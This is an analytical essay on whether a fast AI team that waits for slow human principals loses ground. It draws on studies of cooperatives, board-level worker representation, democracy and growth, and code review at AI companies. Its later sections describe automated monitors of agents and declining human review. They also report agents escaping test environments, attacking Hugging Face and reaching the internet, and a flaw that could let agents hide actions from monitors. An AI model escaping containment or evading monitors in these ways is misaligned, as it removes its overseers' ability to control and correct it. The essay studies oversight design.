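The AI agents in Pilgrim and colleagues' markets competed for 25 rounds, while firms and countries that consult their members have competed for decades against others that don't. If stopping to consult members were a serious handicap at ordinary human speed, it should have shown up by now in bankruptcies, lost sales or slow growth.

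### Cooperatives that outlive their rivals

In a worker cooperative, the workers control the firm, usually with one vote each. Economists have given several reasons why such firms should fail. Members disagree about pay, effort and risk, while investors mostly agree that they want profit. A member who plans to leave in five years has little reason to vote for a machine that pays for itself in ten. Lenders may also worry about a borrower whose staff set their own wages.

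Burdín (2013), in *Are Worker-Managed Firms Really More Likely to Fail?*, tested these predictions on Uruguay's social security records, which give the month each firm opened and closed. He followed 29,125 firms founded between 1997 and 2009, including 223 cooperatives. In a Uruguayan cooperative, an assembly of all the members elects a council, which usually picks the managers. During those years 40% of the cooperatives closed, compared with 53% of the conventional firms.

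Part of that gap is unrelated to voting. Uruguayan law requires a cooperative to have at least six members, whereas most conventional firms start with fewer than six workers, and tiny firms fail more often. Cooperatives also pay no employer payroll tax on their members' wages. After Burdín left out the tiny firms and adjusted for tax, a cooperative's risk of closing at any given age was still 29% lower than a conventional firm's.

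The advantage came from services, where the risk was 46% lower. Burdín found no significant difference in manufacturing or transport. Services need little machinery, so difficulty borrowing does the least harm there.

Burdín found that cooperatives' survival advantage was slightly larger in the boom of 2004 to 2007 than in the crisis of 1999 to 2002. If members were keeping bad firms alive to save their own jobs, it should have been larger in the crisis, when other jobs were scarce. Steady employment seems to matter more. Cooperatives tend to adjust pay instead of laying people off, and differences in how much employment fluctuated explain about a third of the gap in closures.

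Virginie Pérotin's 2016 review, *What do we know about worker co-operatives?*, reaches similar conclusions across countries. It reports that cooperatives survive at least as long as other businesses, and describes them as more productive and more inclined to keep profits in the firm. But Burdín cites a 2009 survey in which Uruguayan cooperatives invested less than conventional firms and produced less value per worker.

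### Why cooperatives are still rare

Fewer than 1% of the firms in Burdín's sample were cooperatives, even though he included only industries that had at least one. Selection acts on how often a type of firm is started as well as on how long it lasts, and Olsen's *The Relative Survival of Worker Cooperatives and Barriers to Their Creation* (2013) attributes the rarity of cooperatives to barriers to creation, not inefficiency. An entrepreneur with a good idea can start a conventional firm, sell it later and keep the gain, whereas the founder of a cooperative has to share the gain with everyone who joins.

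Burdín's figures allow a rough estimate of how fast cooperatives were spreading relative to conventional firms. In an average year, new cooperatives amounted to about 10% of all cooperatives and closures to 7%. For conventional firms, both figures were 11%. If those rates held, cooperatives would need about 150 years to go from 1% of firms to half of them. This estimate may overstate their progress, because surviving conventional firms added jobs faster than surviving cooperatives. The review chapter *The Performance of Workers Cooperatives* also reports that there are few very large cooperatives, though it is unclear whether very large firms are any more common among businesses in general.

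Emulated teams that consult their principals might likewise make fewer fatal mistakes and last longer than their rivals, yet remain rare because the people who pay for new copies get a better return from a different kind of team.

The survival figures also need some discounting because of how cooperatives begin. *Survival advantage of worker buyouts over newly created worker-owned firms* (2021) reports that in France, cooperatives formed when workers bought a sound business have a 32% lower risk of closing than those that workers started from scratch. The purchased businesses had already survived their most dangerous years. Burdín avoids most of this problem by following every firm from its founding, but he can't observe would-be cooperatives that never opened for lack of a loan. He also warns that cooperatives may attract unusually motivated workers.

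### Employee seats on company boards

A law that imposes consultation on some firms and not on others avoids most of these problems. Germany passed one in 1994 as a political compromise. Until then, workers had elected at least a third of the supervisory board even in small stock corporations. This board appoints and dismisses the managers and often has to approve large investments. The government wanted to abolish the rule for corporations with up to 500 employees, and the opposition wanted to keep it. Under the compromise, existing corporations kept their worker directors for good, while those founded from 10 August 1994 onwards had none unless they grew past 500 employees.

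Until August 1994, Germany required most new stock corporations to give workers a third of the seats on their supervisory boards. A reform that took effect on 10 August exempted new ones with fewer than 500 employees. *Labor in the Boardroom* (Jäger, Schoefer and Heining, 2019) compares corporations founded in the two years before that date with those founded in the two years after. Politicians had agreed on the reform only in late May, so founders had little time to choose which rules would apply to them, and the number of new corporations didn't jump after the cutoff. About half of the firms in each group were still in business after 20 years.

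The other results slightly favour worker directors but are very uncertain. The table gives the range of estimates from the main comparisons in log points, which are close to percentages when small.

| Outcome | Effect of worker directors | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Value added per worker | +2 to +8 | 11 to 12 |
| Revenue | +16 to +30 | about 26 |
| Buildings, equipment and other fixed assets per worker | +44 to +59 | 25 to 27 |

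Michael Jensen and William Meckling predicted in 1979 that workers with a say over the firm would start "eating it up" instead of investing. The last row is evidence against that prediction. The productivity evidence is weaker than it looks, because another method that Jäger and colleagues tried gave large negative estimates with margins of error about twice as wide.

The selection argument requires only small differences in growth, which these margins of error could hide. If corporations without worker directors grew by 4% a year and those with them by 3.8%, a growth penalty of about 0.05, the second group would be only 3% smaller after 16 years, too small a difference to detect in these data. Even a firm that grew at 2% would be about 27% smaller, which falls just inside the margin of error of the least favourable revenue estimate. The German reform shows that worker directors don't ruin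 companies, but it can't show that *d* is zero.

Finland offers a cleaner test of giving workers a voice without the power to decide. Since 1991, workers in Finnish firms with at least 150 employees have had a right to representation, which firms mostly meet with an advisory council. *Voice at Work* (Harju, Jäger and Schoefer 2024) compared firms above and below that size before and after the law. Labour productivity rose by about 6.7% (standard error 3.1), and firms didn't stay just below 150 employees to avoid the rule. But the representatives whom Harju and colleagues interviewed saw their job as improving communication and didn't think it gave them any direct power to decide. A Finnish manager can listen to the council and go ahead anyway, so most of this is closer to informing workers than to the kind of consultation that matters for a fast team.

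French industrial relations are much more hostile, but the results there are still undramatic. Mina, Moschella and Tiedtke (2025), in *A Seat at the Table*, studied a 2015 law that extended worker directors to firms with at least 1,000 employees. They found fewer departures, fewer temporary contracts, and no sign of harm to firms' performance. The directors may have had little influence on how the companies were run. Harnay, Manseri and Rebérioux (2025), in *Labor empowerment in corporate boards*, found that employee directors rarely sit on board committees, and also found no significant effect on performance.

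In *Worker Voice and Firm Governance*, Jäger and Schoefer (2026) give three explanations for why worker directors have such small effects across Europe. They have little power, since shareholders can nearly always outvote them. Many European firms already listen to their staff informally, so a formal seat adds little. And sectoral wage bargaining and strong labour laws may already deal with the problems that worker directors would otherwise solve. A practice that changes so few decisions can't slow a firm down much, so the absence of harm is weak evidence about the effects of binding consultation.

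Comparisons that don't rely on a reform can be badly misleading. In Norway, workers earn more in firms that have worker directors, but *Do employees benefit from worker representation on corporate boards?* attributes the premium to these firms being larger and more unionised, not to the board seats.

Law also determines how common worker directors are. According to worker-participation.eu's *Board-level employee representation*, the size at which firms must have them ranges from 25 employees in Sweden to 1,000 in France and Luxembourg. Eleven of the countries it covers, including Britain and Spain, have no general rule. If worker directors gave firms a large advantage, owners in those eleven countries would presumably have adopted them voluntarily. Most haven't, perhaps because the gain is small, or because some of it goes to the workers while the owners give up control.

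### Democracy and growth

Democracies consult far more people than firms do, and about far larger questions. In *Democracy Does Cause Growth* (2019), Daron Acemoglu, Suresh Naidu, Pascual Restrepo and James Robinson studied 175 countries from 1960 to 2010. Simply comparing democracies with autocracies would mislead, partly because countries often become democratic during a slump, and economies tend to recover from slumps whoever governs them. Acemoglu and his co-authors therefore compared each country with its own past and allowed for the path of its GDP in the preceding years. They concluded that becoming a democracy raises GDP per head by about 20% in the long run. They got similar results when they used regional waves of democratisation to predict which countries would become democratic.

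If the gain arrives over 25 years, it adds about 0.7 percentage points to annual growth over that period. The gain then levels off, so a democracy would end up richer than an otherwise identical autocracy, but the gap would stop growing.

The slump problem is hard to remove completely. In *Democracy Does Not Cause Growth* (2016), Jennifer Ruiz Pozuelo, Amy Slipowitz and Guillermo Vuletin asked 165 country experts why each transition to democracy had happened. They set aside the transitions caused by economic turmoil and found no effect on growth among the rest. In 2019, Shuowen Chen, Victor Chernozhukov and Iván Fernández-Val reanalysed Acemoglu and his co-authors' data, correcting for a known bias in this type of statistical model, and found a substantially larger long-run effect than the original paper had. Their result supports the original paper's arithmetic, but it doesn't answer the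 objection about why countries democratise.

The older literature was just as divided. In 2008, Hristos Doucouliagos and Mehmet Ulubaşoğlu collected 483 estimates of democracy's effect on economic growth from 84 studies. About 27% were positive and statistically significant, and 15% were negative and significant. Doucouliagos and Ulubaşoğlu concluded that democracy has no direct effect on growth, though it seems to help indirectly, for example through education and lower inflation.

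Credible estimates of democracy's effect on economic growth range from nothing to a sizeable gain, and few people in this debate still defend a large loss. Acemoglu and his co-authors attribute the gain to more investment, schooling and health care, which have little to do with how quickly a government decides. Democratic governments also don't stop work to wait for voters, because they hold elections only every few years and govern on a mandate in between.

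### Fast decisions and advice

Kathleen Eisenhardt's *Making Fast Strategic Decisions in High-Velocity Environments* (1989) examined how long decisions take, which the studies above did not measure. She interviewed the top managers of eight small computer companies about one major decision at each company, such as whether to launch a new product or form an alliance. The fast companies decided within about four months, while the slow ones took at least six, and some took more than a year.

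Eisenhardt found that the companies that decided quickly used more information than the slow ones and considered more alternatives, several at a time. Their chief executives took advice from the whole management team but relied heavily on one or two experienced colleagues, whom she called counsellors. When the team couldn't agree, the chief executive and the manager most concerned made the choice after hearing everybody out. The slow companies held out for consensus or put the decision off until some outside event forced it. The fast companies also performed better.

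Eight companies in one industry are weak evidence, and a successful company may find it easier to decide quickly. Later studies support some of the findings. William Judge and Alex Miller studied 32 biotechnology firms, hospitals and textile companies in 1991. Organisations that considered several alternatives at once decided faster in all three industries, but faster decisions were associated with better performance only in biotechnology, the fast-moving industry. In 2003, Robert Baum and Stefan Wally reported on 318 chief executives whose firms they had followed for four years. Firms that made strategic decisions faster later grew more and earned more.

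This has mixed implications for a fast team. Seeking advice didn't slow down the companies Eisenhardt studied, but the advisers worked in the same building and thought at the same speed as the executives who consulted them. The executives also didn't need their advisers' permission, and the fast companies were the ones that didn't let disagreement delay them. A team that needs its principals' consent is in the position of the slow companies, however fast it is.

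### What carries over to a fast team

A six-week wait is not unusual for a firm. If a supervisory board meets every three months, a proposal that comes up at a random moment waits six and a half weeks, on average, for the next meeting. A team running at a speed-up of 1,000 experiences almost the same wait when a reply takes an hour of real time.

The board and the fast team differ in how much work each answer covers. If the board is approving a factory that takes five years to build, the wait adds about 2.5% to the project, and the firm keeps making its other products in the meantime. A fast team that asks a question after every 40 hours of work spends 25 times as long waiting as working. For its waits to add only 2.5%, it would have to work for about four and a half subjective years per question, or 110 years if each answer took a day.

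The record of boards and elections therefore carries over to a team that asks a few large questions and gets quick answers, but it is almost no evidence about a team that asks every week. The sample is also filtered, because the forms of consultation that have lasted are mostly those that take little time and effort. Cooperatives elect a council instead of voting on every order, and voters choose a government instead of approving each law. Firms that consulted more heavily and failed because of it would mostly be missing from these studies.

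Who gets consulted also matters. A cooperative consults its members, who do the work and live at the same speed as the managers. The closest parallel is a clan of emulations whose copies vote among themselves, which could be fully democratic without consulting any humans. Shareholders and voters are a better comparison for slow human principals, because they own or authorise an organisation that other people run. Both usually accept having a say only at long intervals.

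Consultation may also help firms that run at ordinary speed in a way that consulting human principals wouldn't help a fast team. If information sharing explains the Finnish gain, as Harju and colleagues think, the gain depends on workers knowing things that managers don't. Human principals know what they want and what is happening in the ordinary world, and a fast team needs to hear both. But they fall further behind on the team's own work with every subjective year, so their answers would prevent fewer and fewer of its technical mistakes, while the team would wait just as long for each answer.

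Cooperatives and worker directors also had outside help. Uruguay gave its cooperatives a tax break. German law made worker directors permanent in the older corporations, and the Federal Constitutional Court upheld the arrangement in 2014 against a challenge from shareholders. A fast team that consults could have similar protection if legislators wrote it and customers or investors paid for it. But the hardware to run a mind at a thousand times human speed would probably be expensive, which would make such a team more like a manufacturer than a service firm. Uruguay's cooperatives did best in services, where a firm can start without much capital, and Burdín found that they had no advantage in manufacturing.

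## What AI companies do when human review is the slowest step

Organisations that answer to boards or voters have mostly learned to ask them few questions. Software companies have had much less time to adjust to slow human review. An AI agent can write a change to a program in minutes, but the change then waits for a human colleague to read it. This is the closest real case to a fast team with slow principals, though a mild one, because the wait lasts hours or days and the reviewers are employees who only stand in for owners and customers.

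Programmers submit a change as a pull request, a set of edits that someone else reads before it joins the main version of the program. This counts as consultation because the change is on hold until the reviewer answers, and the reviewer can refuse it.

### A company that doubled its output

In June 2025, the technology chief of a mid-sized company that sells software to businesses told its engineers to use AI to double, within a year, the number of pull requests each of them merged. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers through 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026. The study used the company's internal records, and nobody at the company took part in the analysis.

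| | Before the target | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Total pull requests, relative to early 2025 | 1 | 3.1 |
| Number of reviewers, relative to early 2025 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

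The share of pull requests that no colleague looked at rose from 11% to 32% while the total volume tripled, so the number of such pull requests grew roughly ninefold. Reviewers commented on about two-thirds more pull requests than before, but the typical reviewer also approved pull requests without comment about twice as often.

He and colleagues found no sign of a sudden fall in quality. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes fell slightly. Developers were about five percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the week after merging AI-written code, but they were also about five points more likely to open a new feature, so they may simply have been busier. The merge rate gradually fell from 91% to 85%. He and colleagues treat this decline as slight, though the unmerged share grew by two-thirds, from 9% to 15%. None of these measures would detect a weakness that surfaces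 a year later, or code that nobody at the company understands any more.

Careful review never became faster than it was before the surge. Among pull requests with a written human comment, the slowest tenth took at least 63 hours from the first saved edit to the end of review before the surge, 114 hours at the peak, and about 73 hours in 2026. For all merged pull requests, the same measure peaked at 66 hours and then fell because a growing share skipped careful review.

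AI accounts for only part of the doubling. Developers chose when to adopt the tools, and the company changed in other ways over the same months. After allowing for changes that affected everyone, He and colleagues estimate a gain of about 1.5 times for a developer using AI as heavily as people did in April 2026. Their estimates of the average effect of adoption range from 14% to 42%, depending on the method. The company paid for unlimited use of the tools, so the researchers consider their result closer to an upper bound than to an industry average.

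### More code, few more products

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) tracked more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and review code, and matched each one who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. The tools ranged from autocomplete to agents that work alone. Developers who adopted all of them wrote about 17 times as many lines of code, opened 2.5 times as many pull requests and worked on 1.5 times as many projects. But they published only 1.3 times as many releases, the packaged versions that go out to users.

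Demirer and colleagues explain this with a model in which every stage combines the previous stage's output with human effort. Their results fit an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that more AI output is a poor replacement for the human effort that follows it. Using 0.25 instead of 0.61 would lower Tadepalli's ceiling on the gain from automating nine-tenths of research tasks from about 370-fold to about 22-fold. The comparison is rough because the two models have different structures, but it shows that the gain depends heavily on whether anything can replace the person at the next stage.

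Review may not be the bottleneck. Seventeen times as many lines may include a lot of padding, and a developer with more code doesn't necessarily have more ideas worth releasing. Demirer and colleagues also looked at four app marketplaces. New apps had become more common since mid-2025, sharply in two of the stores, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not risen in any of them. The study couldn't determine whether the extra apps were poor or people needed time to find them. It relies mainly on public code and leaves out most software that companies build for their own use.

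### How much help the agents still need

The AI laboratories' published figures on their own research are all self-reported. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that almost all evidence about the automation of AI research comes from patchy, voluntary releases like these.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research organisation was using 3.1 hours of agent work for every hour of human work. If the staff had spent all their working time watching the agents, they could have given each hour of agent work about 19 minutes of attention.

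The agents still needed some of that attention. OpenAI grouped tasks by how long a person would take to do them, and used an AI classifier to judge whether each had succeeded. Over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group involved at least one human intervention. If a typical task in this group would take a person six hours, and interventions come at a steady rate, then the agents did at most about nine hours' worth of work between interventions on average. A fast team that needed help that often and waited an hour each time would have an effective speed of at most about nine, compared with 40 for the team in the earlier example.

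This estimate is loose because OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome it couldn't determine and counted only successes, which excludes agents that failed because nobody stepped in. An intervention may also be a person correcting an agent that never asked for help. The figure therefore measures how much steering the work took, and is only weak evidence of whether the agents stop when they should.

OpenAI's researchers have also been asking each other for help less often. Posts to one of the main internal technical support channels have declined, and several teams that held office hours for researchers with broken experiments report falling attendance. One team has stopped holding them. This probably does remove a bottleneck, as OpenAI says, but a team that fixes other people's experiments also learns what they are working on, and it misses out on that knowledge when they take their problems to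 an agent.

Anthropic uses internal records, such as Slack messages, to rate its research work on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, its AI model, Claude, "led" 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. The AI leads when it does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. More than 90% of the work was at this level or the one below, where the AI does large parts of a task under close direction. None of the work was fully autonomous.

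The index doesn't measure how closely people supervise. An engineer who reads every line and one who glances at the result both count as supervising. If reviewers' attention declines as it did at the company He and colleagues studied, the rating could stay the same while supervision became much weaker.

### Automated review and sampling

Companies have mainly responded to the delay by letting software do the checking, which is how the company with the doubling target kept up. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) surveyed and interviewed developers, only 1% of whom had no experience of AI review. Between 39% and 46% used AI to draft review comments that they then checked, and 13% to 23% let it comment on its own. A quarter used it to decide which changes needed their attention. The interviews suggest that the growing number of pull requests pushed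 people towards AI review.

People who run many agents at once get the least checking from colleagues. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers public code from 224 organisations, including 179 prominent AI developers. Somebody other than the author formally reviewed fewer than 30% of the pull requests from people running many agents, compared with about 50% in early 2024. The review rate for AI-assisted pull requests in general was typically about eight percentage points lower than for others. That gap disappears when the figures are weighted by contributor, so a few prolific people probably caused it. Reviewers also wrote fewer comments per thousand lines on all kinds of code, including code with no trace of AI. Laboratories may treat their private code more carefully than the code they publish.

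*On Autopilot?* (2026), a study of open-source projects, reports that 79% of the merged pull requests written with AI had no review or comment from anybody else. Reviewers may also be more lenient with outsiders who use AI than with core members who do. In the same study, contributors who owned little of the code got AI-assisted changes approved faster, and with less scrutiny, than core members did. For changes written without AI, core members got the faster approval and lighter scrutiny. Perhaps outsiders used AI for small, safe fixes, but reviewers may also trust tidy code more than its author's record justifies.

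Anthropic checks its agents' actions automatically and sends a small sample to people. In August, about 30,000 agents were working on its most-used internal platform at any one time. An automatic monitor checked every action before it happened, more than a billion in the month, and blocked about one in 47,000. A second system examined the records afterwards, picked out roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for more automated review, and sent about 50 of the most serious cases to people, or about one for every four and a half million actions. Engineers also supervise their own agents and review code, so people see much more than these 50 cases. But the 50 cases reach people after the agent has acted, so only the software can block those actions.

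Reviewing a random sample catches repeated faults much more reliably than single mistakes. Suppose reviewers carefully read a random 21% of pull requests and always recognise a particular fault. They have a 21% chance of catching it if it occurs once, but if it occurs in ten separate pull requests, their chance of catching it at least once is 1 − 0.79¹⁰, or about 91%. A company can therefore rely on sampling with some confidence for ordinary code, where it can go back and repair the earlier cases. An action that nobody can undo has to be caught the first time, and the chance of that is only 21%.

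### Agents that no longer ask

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, used to ask its user for permission before it changed a file or ran a command. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, this meant users could not start a large task and walk away. In August 2026 the company switched the default on most of its subscription plans to an automatic classifier that judges each action, and in October it announced the same change for most of its other Claude apps. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, the permission prompts return.

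Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users accepted 97% of permission prompts. That doesn't prove carelessness, since most commands are harmless. To test whether people check what they approve, Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to do coding work and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. Auto mode's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

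The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Hendrycks imagined this kind of decline taking months or years, but here it happened within one session.

The testers refused only six commands that the classifier let through, so adding human review would have raised the number stopped from 937 to 943 of the 1,053. The comparison is weaker evidence because the testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, and because Anthropic sells the product that did better. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

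Many users had already stopped the agent from asking for permission. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts switched off, and almost half of command-line users had set standing permissions for shell commands, most of them broad enough to allow nearly anything. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice*, a summary of an earlier Anthropic study, reports that users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions and did so more often as they gained experience. So customers seem to select against agents that ask about every step.

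The same customers pay attention to larger questions. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of single commands. Some of the gap must come from plans being more debatable than commands, but it still fits what Liu and colleagues found about asking only at key decisions.

OpenAI describes a similar division of labour, in which people set its research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to release a system. As evidence, it reports that high-level planning makes up a minimal fraction of the text its agents produce. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because plans are short. An agent could choose the direction of a month's work in one paragraph and then write 50,000 lines of code.

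Some companies schedule agents to work while human reviewers are away. Nuro, a customer Anthropic describes, runs research agents overnight so that finished pull requests are ready for review by morning. A fast team could do the same with a mandate that covers the hours its principals sleep, though the night would feel far longer to the team than to its principals.

### Whether reviewing less pays

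There is some evidence that companies and developers that do less review also work faster. Anthropic reports that, among business customers that adopted Claude Code's automatic mode, the people who used it merged or submitted about 25% more pull requests. But they chose to use it, and eager adopters tend to already differ from other people. At the company He and colleagues studied, early adopters of AI tools were far more productive than their coworkers even before they adopted the tools. AI-assisted changes in open-source projects also moved faster when they got less review, but easy changes would get less review and move faster anyway. None of these studies randomly assigned people to more or less review.

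The gains look smaller for research as a whole than for code. Anthropic said in August that AI had made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe AI had doubled the pace, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

There seems to be no published evidence that companies with less review win customers from those with more. The study by He and colleagues covers one company, the study by Demirer and colleagues covers individual developers and app stores, and the laboratories report on themselves. A proper test would follow similar companies with the same tools and different review rules for several years, and compare their sales and accidents.

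The existing figures give a rough upper limit on the growth penalty. If the company with the doubling target had insisted that people keep commenting on 39% of pull requests, and its reviewers had commented on no more pull requests than they actually did, its total output could have grown only about 1.7-fold instead of 3.1-fold. Measured in doublings, *d* would be about 0.55, a severe penalty.

The penalty for the business would almost certainly have been smaller. The company could have hired more reviewers or asked its existing ones to spend less time writing code. If the extra pull requests turned into products as slowly as those in Demirer and colleagues' data, they were also worth less than one would expect from their number. Customers might have preferred the checked version if they had known about it, but most software buyers can't see how much of a supplier's private code a person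 has read, and the one company whose records He and colleagues examined remains anonymous.

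## Whether commitments to wait for the public hold

A company can cut back on human review without telling anybody, so outsiders can't rely much on its private intention to keep consulting people. Several devices could make a fast team's promise to wait harder to break.

| Device | How it works | Who could enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Speed limit | Nobody may run minds, or improve AI models, faster than a set rate | Whoever controls or inspects the hardware |
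| Checkpoints with a public veto | The team stops on fixed dates and the public can refuse to let it go on | A court or agency that can cut off the machines |
| Slow members with authority | A person at human speed must approve certain actions | Whoever sets the team's access controls |
| Overseer copies | A trusted copy of a mind can undo changes to it | Whoever holds the saved states |
| Outside evaluators | Independent people work inside the organisation and publish what they find | Regulators, customers and voters who act on the findings |
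| Conditional agreements | A rule binds each party once its rivals accept it | The parties, through inspectors |

### How the devices work

Enforcing a speed limit requires a way to measure speed. An inspector with access to an em's hardware could count how many simulation steps it runs each second. Progress at an AI company is harder to measure. The AI Futures Project uses "pacing" to mean moderating when developers in a country, or in the world, reach a given level of capability. According to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #196*, OpenAI published figures in November 2026 on how the perplexity of its models had improved and proposed using them as a pacing measure. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. A company could stay within a limit on perplexity and still make its models far more capable through later training on tasks.

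A checkpoint can require a team to stop until the public approves, or let it continue until the public objects. Under the first rule, every checkpoint takes at least as long as a vote. Under the second, the team loses no time, but at *s* = 1,000 it lives through 38 years during a two-week vote and may have finished the work that voters wanted to forbid by the time the vote ends.

A slow member can't follow the work of a fast team, so they need authority over a few steps that the team can't bypass, such as spending money, making new copies or sending anything outside. The team still chooses what the slow member reads before deciding.

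Bostrom suggested a trusted copy that would have a limited period in which to undo a change to a mind. This is one form of what he calls a "safety pact", in which overseers step in if they believe that, before the change, the mind would have disapproved of the result. He was concerned with preferences that shift when a mind installs or learns new abilities. The overseer judges by what the earlier self would have wanted, so it protects the public only if the earlier self wanted to answer to the public.

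The principals of a fast team could save a copy of it on the day it accepts its mandate, keep the copy paused, and wake it to oversee the team for one subjective day in each of the team's subjective years. After a clock year at *s* = 1,000, the copy would have lived 2.7 years and the team a thousand, and running the copy would have taken about 0.3% as much hardware as running the team. But restoring the team to its last saved state would erase everything it had learned since then, and would not undo anything it had built.

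Conditional agreements address the fear of losing ground, since a company that agrees to stop only if its rivals stop gives up nothing by agreeing. But the condition may never be met. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 takes effect only after 44 named countries have ratified it, and because several haven't, it was still not in force more than a quarter of a century later. Almost every country has stopped testing anyway, and the monitoring stations built for the treaty can detect tests by the few that haven't.

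### What happened when stock exchanges slowed trading

Researchers have measured what happens when stock exchanges reduce the reward for speed. When news changes what a share is worth, the fastest trader can buy at the old price before whoever offered that price can withdraw it. Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim, in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (2015), studied two investments that track the same American share index, one traded in Chicago and the other in New York. In 2005 a profitable gap between their prices typically lasted 97 thousandths of a second. By 2011 it lasted seven, but the profit from a typical gap had hardly changed. Traders had spent heavily to capture the same profits sooner, including about $300 million on a cable that cut three thousandths of a second from the round trip between the two cities.

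Matteo Aquilina, Budish and Peter O'Neill (2022) later examined message records from the London Stock Exchange. Traders raced each other about once a minute in each large company's shares. The typical race lasted five to ten millionths of a second, and races accounted for about a fifth of trading volume. They estimated that removing the races would lower investors' trading costs by 17%.

Budish, Cramton and Shim proposed that exchanges collect orders for a short interval, perhaps a tenth of a second, and then execute them together at one price. If the interval is *τ* and one trader is faster than another by *δ*, the extra speed matters only when news arrives in the last *δ* of an interval, or a fraction *δ*/*τ* of the time. With an interval of a tenth of a second and an advantage of a ten-thousandth of a second, that fraction is one in a thousand.

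The same idea would help a fast team that consults its principals. In the earlier patent race, such a team finished about ten days after one that didn't consult, and always lost. If the patent office treated all applications from the same quarter as simultaneous and chose between them on merit, the consulting team would be too late only if the quarter ended within those ten days, which would happen about 11% of the time.

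Exchanges have mostly tried a weaker remedy called a speed bump. The American exchange IEX sends incoming orders through a 38-mile coil of optical fibre, which delays them by 350 millionths of a second. Everybody waits equally long, so the fastest trader still arrives first. The bump protects slower investors only because IEX tracks prices elsewhere without the delay and updates certain orders already on its book before a fast trader can reach them. A compulsory wait for AI companies would also leave them in the same order, and would help the public only if somebody used the time to check something.

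IEX became a full exchange in 2016 and handled only about 2 to 3% of American share trading in the following years. NYSE American copied IEX's delay in 2017 and dropped it in 2019. The Canadian exchange TSX Alpha adopted a random delay of one to three thousandths of a second in 2015 but exempted some orders. Haoming Chen and colleagues found that this raised trading costs across the market, while a Bank of Canada study found no such effect.

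The Taiwan Stock Exchange ran batch auctions, eventually every five seconds, until it replaced them with continuous trading in March 2020. It wanted to trade the way other large markets do. It had almost no domestic competition for the trades it handled, so it wasn't forced to change by losing business to a faster rival.

Budish, Robin Lee and Shim have since argued that exchanges won't adopt batch auctions on their own, because they earn money by selling fast connections and data. A new exchange that used auctions could win customers, but established exchanges could then copy it, and the newcomer might never recover its costs. Like the worker cooperatives, IEX has survived without taking over the market, because enough customers want protection from faster traders to keep a slow exchange in business.

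### Promises to pause

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, lists features that leading companies' safety policies share, including commitments to halt development if dangerous capabilities emerge before the safeguards for them are ready. Anthropic made such a commitment in its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, and dropped it in the February 2026 version. Semafor reported at the time that, under the new version, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

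Anthropic's pledge lasted about 29 months. Under the policy that replaced it, the company's restraint depends on how far behind its rivals are, rather like a conditional agreement that no rival has signed. The selection argument predicts this outcome for a promise that one competitor makes alone. But this is a single case, and Anthropic has since slowed down for other reasons.

OpenAI's two training pauses followed accidents. In July 2026 its agents broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In August the company suspended some training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold until the 28th, as it explained in *Path to Astra*. In September a research model used a configuration error to reach the internet, and OpenAI stopped training its most capable models. That pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI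 model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

During the 11 days, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from their restricted environments, then fixed the flaws they found. It resumed training on 1 October and announced this on 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). METR and Redwood Research had found further weaknesses in an earlier review, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them that it had patched everything affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

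Both pauses seem to have been real, and both ended when OpenAI itself was satisfied. The public did not learn that the second had ended until three weeks later. OpenAI also gave up little in that pause, which lasted 11 days, less than a quarter of the seven weeks for which a leading model typically stays on top.

In November, Anthropic announced a six-week delay in training its next model, though no accident had preceded it. The company also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, and began waiting 14 days before using a newly trained model for research on later ones. That wait is less than a quarter of the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require of all American companies, and the difference roughly indicates how much restraint competition removes.

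ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that earlier that month METR had judged that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year before. If so, a company that lost six weeks every year would still progress about 1.8 times as fast as it used to. Outsiders can't easily check METR's figure. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote that the company had redacted a lot, partly because explaining the speed-up would help others go faster.

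### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators access like that of its employees, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to do the same. Apollo Research, another testing organisation, gives the main reason for this access in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026): evaluators have usually tested a finished model shortly before release, but the problem behind the Hugging Face attack arose much earlier in development.

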